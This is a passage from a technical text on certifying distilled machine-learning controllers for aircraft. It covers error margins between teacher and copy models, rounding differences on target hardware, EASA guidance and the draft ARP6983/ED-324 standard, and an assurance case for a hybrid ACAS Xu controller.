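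*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for applying a trained model's test results to the version that runs on an aircraft, when the difference between their outputs is bounded. The same arithmetic works for a teacher and its copy. Let R be the largest error the requirement allows and E the teacher's largest error on the test set. If the copy's output never differs from the teacher's by more than R − E on that set, the copy also meets the requirement there. For example, if the limit is 5 metres and the teacher's largest error is 4.2 metres, the copy's output may differ from the teacher's by up to 0.8 metres.

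Averages such as mean squared error need more care. Valot and colleagues reserve a margin of ε² + 2ε|b| for mean squared error, where ε is the largest difference between the models and b is the average error of the model they start from. Positive and negative errors cancel in b, so this margin can be too small. Suppose a teacher's errors are +1 and −1, and the copy's are +1.1 and −1.1. The mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.21, but the formula gives a margin of only 0.01. Replacing |b| with the average absolute error, which is 1 here, gives the correct margin of 0.21.

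If a model chooses the action with the highest score, small differences in the scores can change its choice. When each of the copy's scores is within ε of the teacher's, the copy is certain to choose the same action only where the teacher's best score exceeds its second-best by more than 2ε. All these margins cover only single outputs on the inputs that the engineer checked. For a closed loop, the engineer has to bound the distance between whole runs, for example with the conformal method from the previous section.

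A fresh proof takes more work but doesn't depend on the teacher being safe. It is the only one of the three methods that can establish a safety property the teacher lacks.

### The trained model and the implemented model

The proofs in earlier sections are mostly about the copy as a mathematical object, but a vehicle runs a compiled program. The engineer therefore has to account for both how the trained copy differs from the teacher and how the compiled program differs from the trained copy.

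Even a five-node tree can change when it is implemented on hardware. The pole's tree pushes left if ω ≤ −0.201, but a 32-bit number cannot represent −0.201 exactly, and the nearest available value is about −0.201000005. If the program stores this threshold in 32 bits but receives measurements in 64 bits, a measurement of −0.201 fails the test. If the angle test has also failed, the tree then pushes right instead of left. The engineer can guard against this by proving that both actions are safe in a narrow band around each threshold.

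Networks have many more opportunities for such changes. Valot and colleagues define four levels at which engineers can describe a model:

- Level 0 gives the formulas, with ideal real numbers.
- Level 1 adds the number formats and what happens when a result does not fit. An 8-bit integer, for instance, runs from −128 to 127, so it cannot hold 127 + 1.
- Level 2 fixes the order of every operation, because with rounding (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).
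- Level 3 specifies how the compiler and processor carry out each operation. A processor may keep an intermediate result at extra precision, for example, or round it when moving it to memory.

If two versions match at level 3, their outputs are identical bit for bit. At lower levels, the engineer has to allow for a larger difference between them. Valot and colleagues propose a margin as a compromise between repeating every test on the final hardware and reproducing the training software's arithmetic exactly. Exact reproduction takes a great deal of work, and it works for only one version of that software.

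EASA's guidance distinguishes between trained and implemented models. Engineers traditionally draw system development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and the matching tests up the right. EASA and the aircraft machine learning company Daedalean (2021) describe a W-shaped version for machine learning. In the first half, developers prepare the data, train the model and verify it. In the second half, they implement the model on the target hardware and verify it again.

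EASA's 2024 guidance asks applicants to do the following in the second half:

- set tolerances for the difference between the outputs of the two versions
- record each conversion or optimisation and check its effect
- verify that the required properties still hold
- assess differences between the training and target platforms, unless they repeat the full verification on the target
- test the model on the target hardware, including with the sensors connected.

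If a change such as pruning affects a network's behaviour, EASA requires developers to return to the first half of the W-shaped process and verify the changed model. Distilling a network into a tree usually changes its behaviour much more than pruning does, so by the same logic the tree should go through the whole W as a new model.

EASA's rules for *surrogate models* support this reading. A surrogate approximates a more accurate model, typically a physics simulation used in aircraft design, but takes less computation to run. EASA applies all its usual objectives to machine-learned surrogates and adds two more. Applicants must document how accurate the reference model is, and identify and reduce the uncertainty that the surrogate adds. EASA describes a surrogate that replaces a physics-based model as "another step away from reality". A copied policy is also a further step away, because it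 adds its own errors to any the teacher already makes.

### The standards in 2026

EASA says its 2024 concept paper is not definitive guidance, although applicants can use it to prepare for approval. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. According to EASA (2026), a proposed new issue of the concept paper adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no human present. Consultation on the new issue ran until 12 August 2026.

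The industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 (SAE's G-34 and EUROCAE's WG-114). Its main document is numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) states that the draft's main aim for implementation is to preserve the trained model's behaviour on the final hardware.

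A draft went out for comment in August 2025, as EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced. The committee's slides from that month, in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

Valot and colleagues report that the first version of the standard will cover only supervised models that do not learn during operation, and only functions whose failure would have minor or major consequences, the two least serious categories that matter for safety. A wrong collision-avoidance advisory could contribute to a fatal accident, so the first version would probably not be enough for a system like ACAS Xu. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. A copy trained on a teacher's recorded answers is a supervised model, so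 it may fall within the standard's scope even if the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning. The engineer would still have to justify treating the teacher's answers as correct.

### The assurance case for a hybrid controller

An *assurance case* is a written argument that connects a claim about safety to the evidence for it. In 2022 Christophe Gabreau and colleagues published one for a version of ACAS Xu that combines neural networks with a safety net. They set it out in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that divides a claim into smaller claims until each rests on specific evidence. Christensen and colleagues summarise the central argument, which has four steps:

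1. The ACAS Xu table is the specification.
2. Engineers have found every place where the networks might give an advisory that differs from the table's.
3. In those places, the safety net supplies the table's advisory.
4. The combined controller therefore always matches the specification.

This argument avoids the difficulty of bounding how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used in development, because a finite table has no new data. EASA asks applicants for such a bound, but accepts that for large models it is often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data. Christensen and colleagues, who built a similar system, train and test their networks on the same complete list of states. This would be a serious mistake in most machine learning, but here it lets them find every error on the grid.

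However, using the table as the specification does not establish the first premise. The combined controller reproduces any mistakes in the table, so someone still has to provide evidence that the table's advisories prevent collisions.

The match must also hold on the aircraft's own computer. Christensen and colleagues argue that a check of every state satisfies EASA's objective for testing the implemented model against its requirements. But EASA expects those tests to run on the target hardware with the sensors connected, and the researchers trained and timed their systems on a workstation. If two of a network's scores are almost equal in a state for which the safety net has no entry, different rounding on another processor could reverse their order.

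Repeating the check on the aircraft's computer would close this gap for the grid, though tests with the sensors would still be necessary. VerticalCAS, the larger of the two systems, has about 36 million states, and the workstation's processor took an average of 46 microseconds per advisory, so going through every state would take it about 28 minutes. A flight computer a hundred times slower would need about two days.
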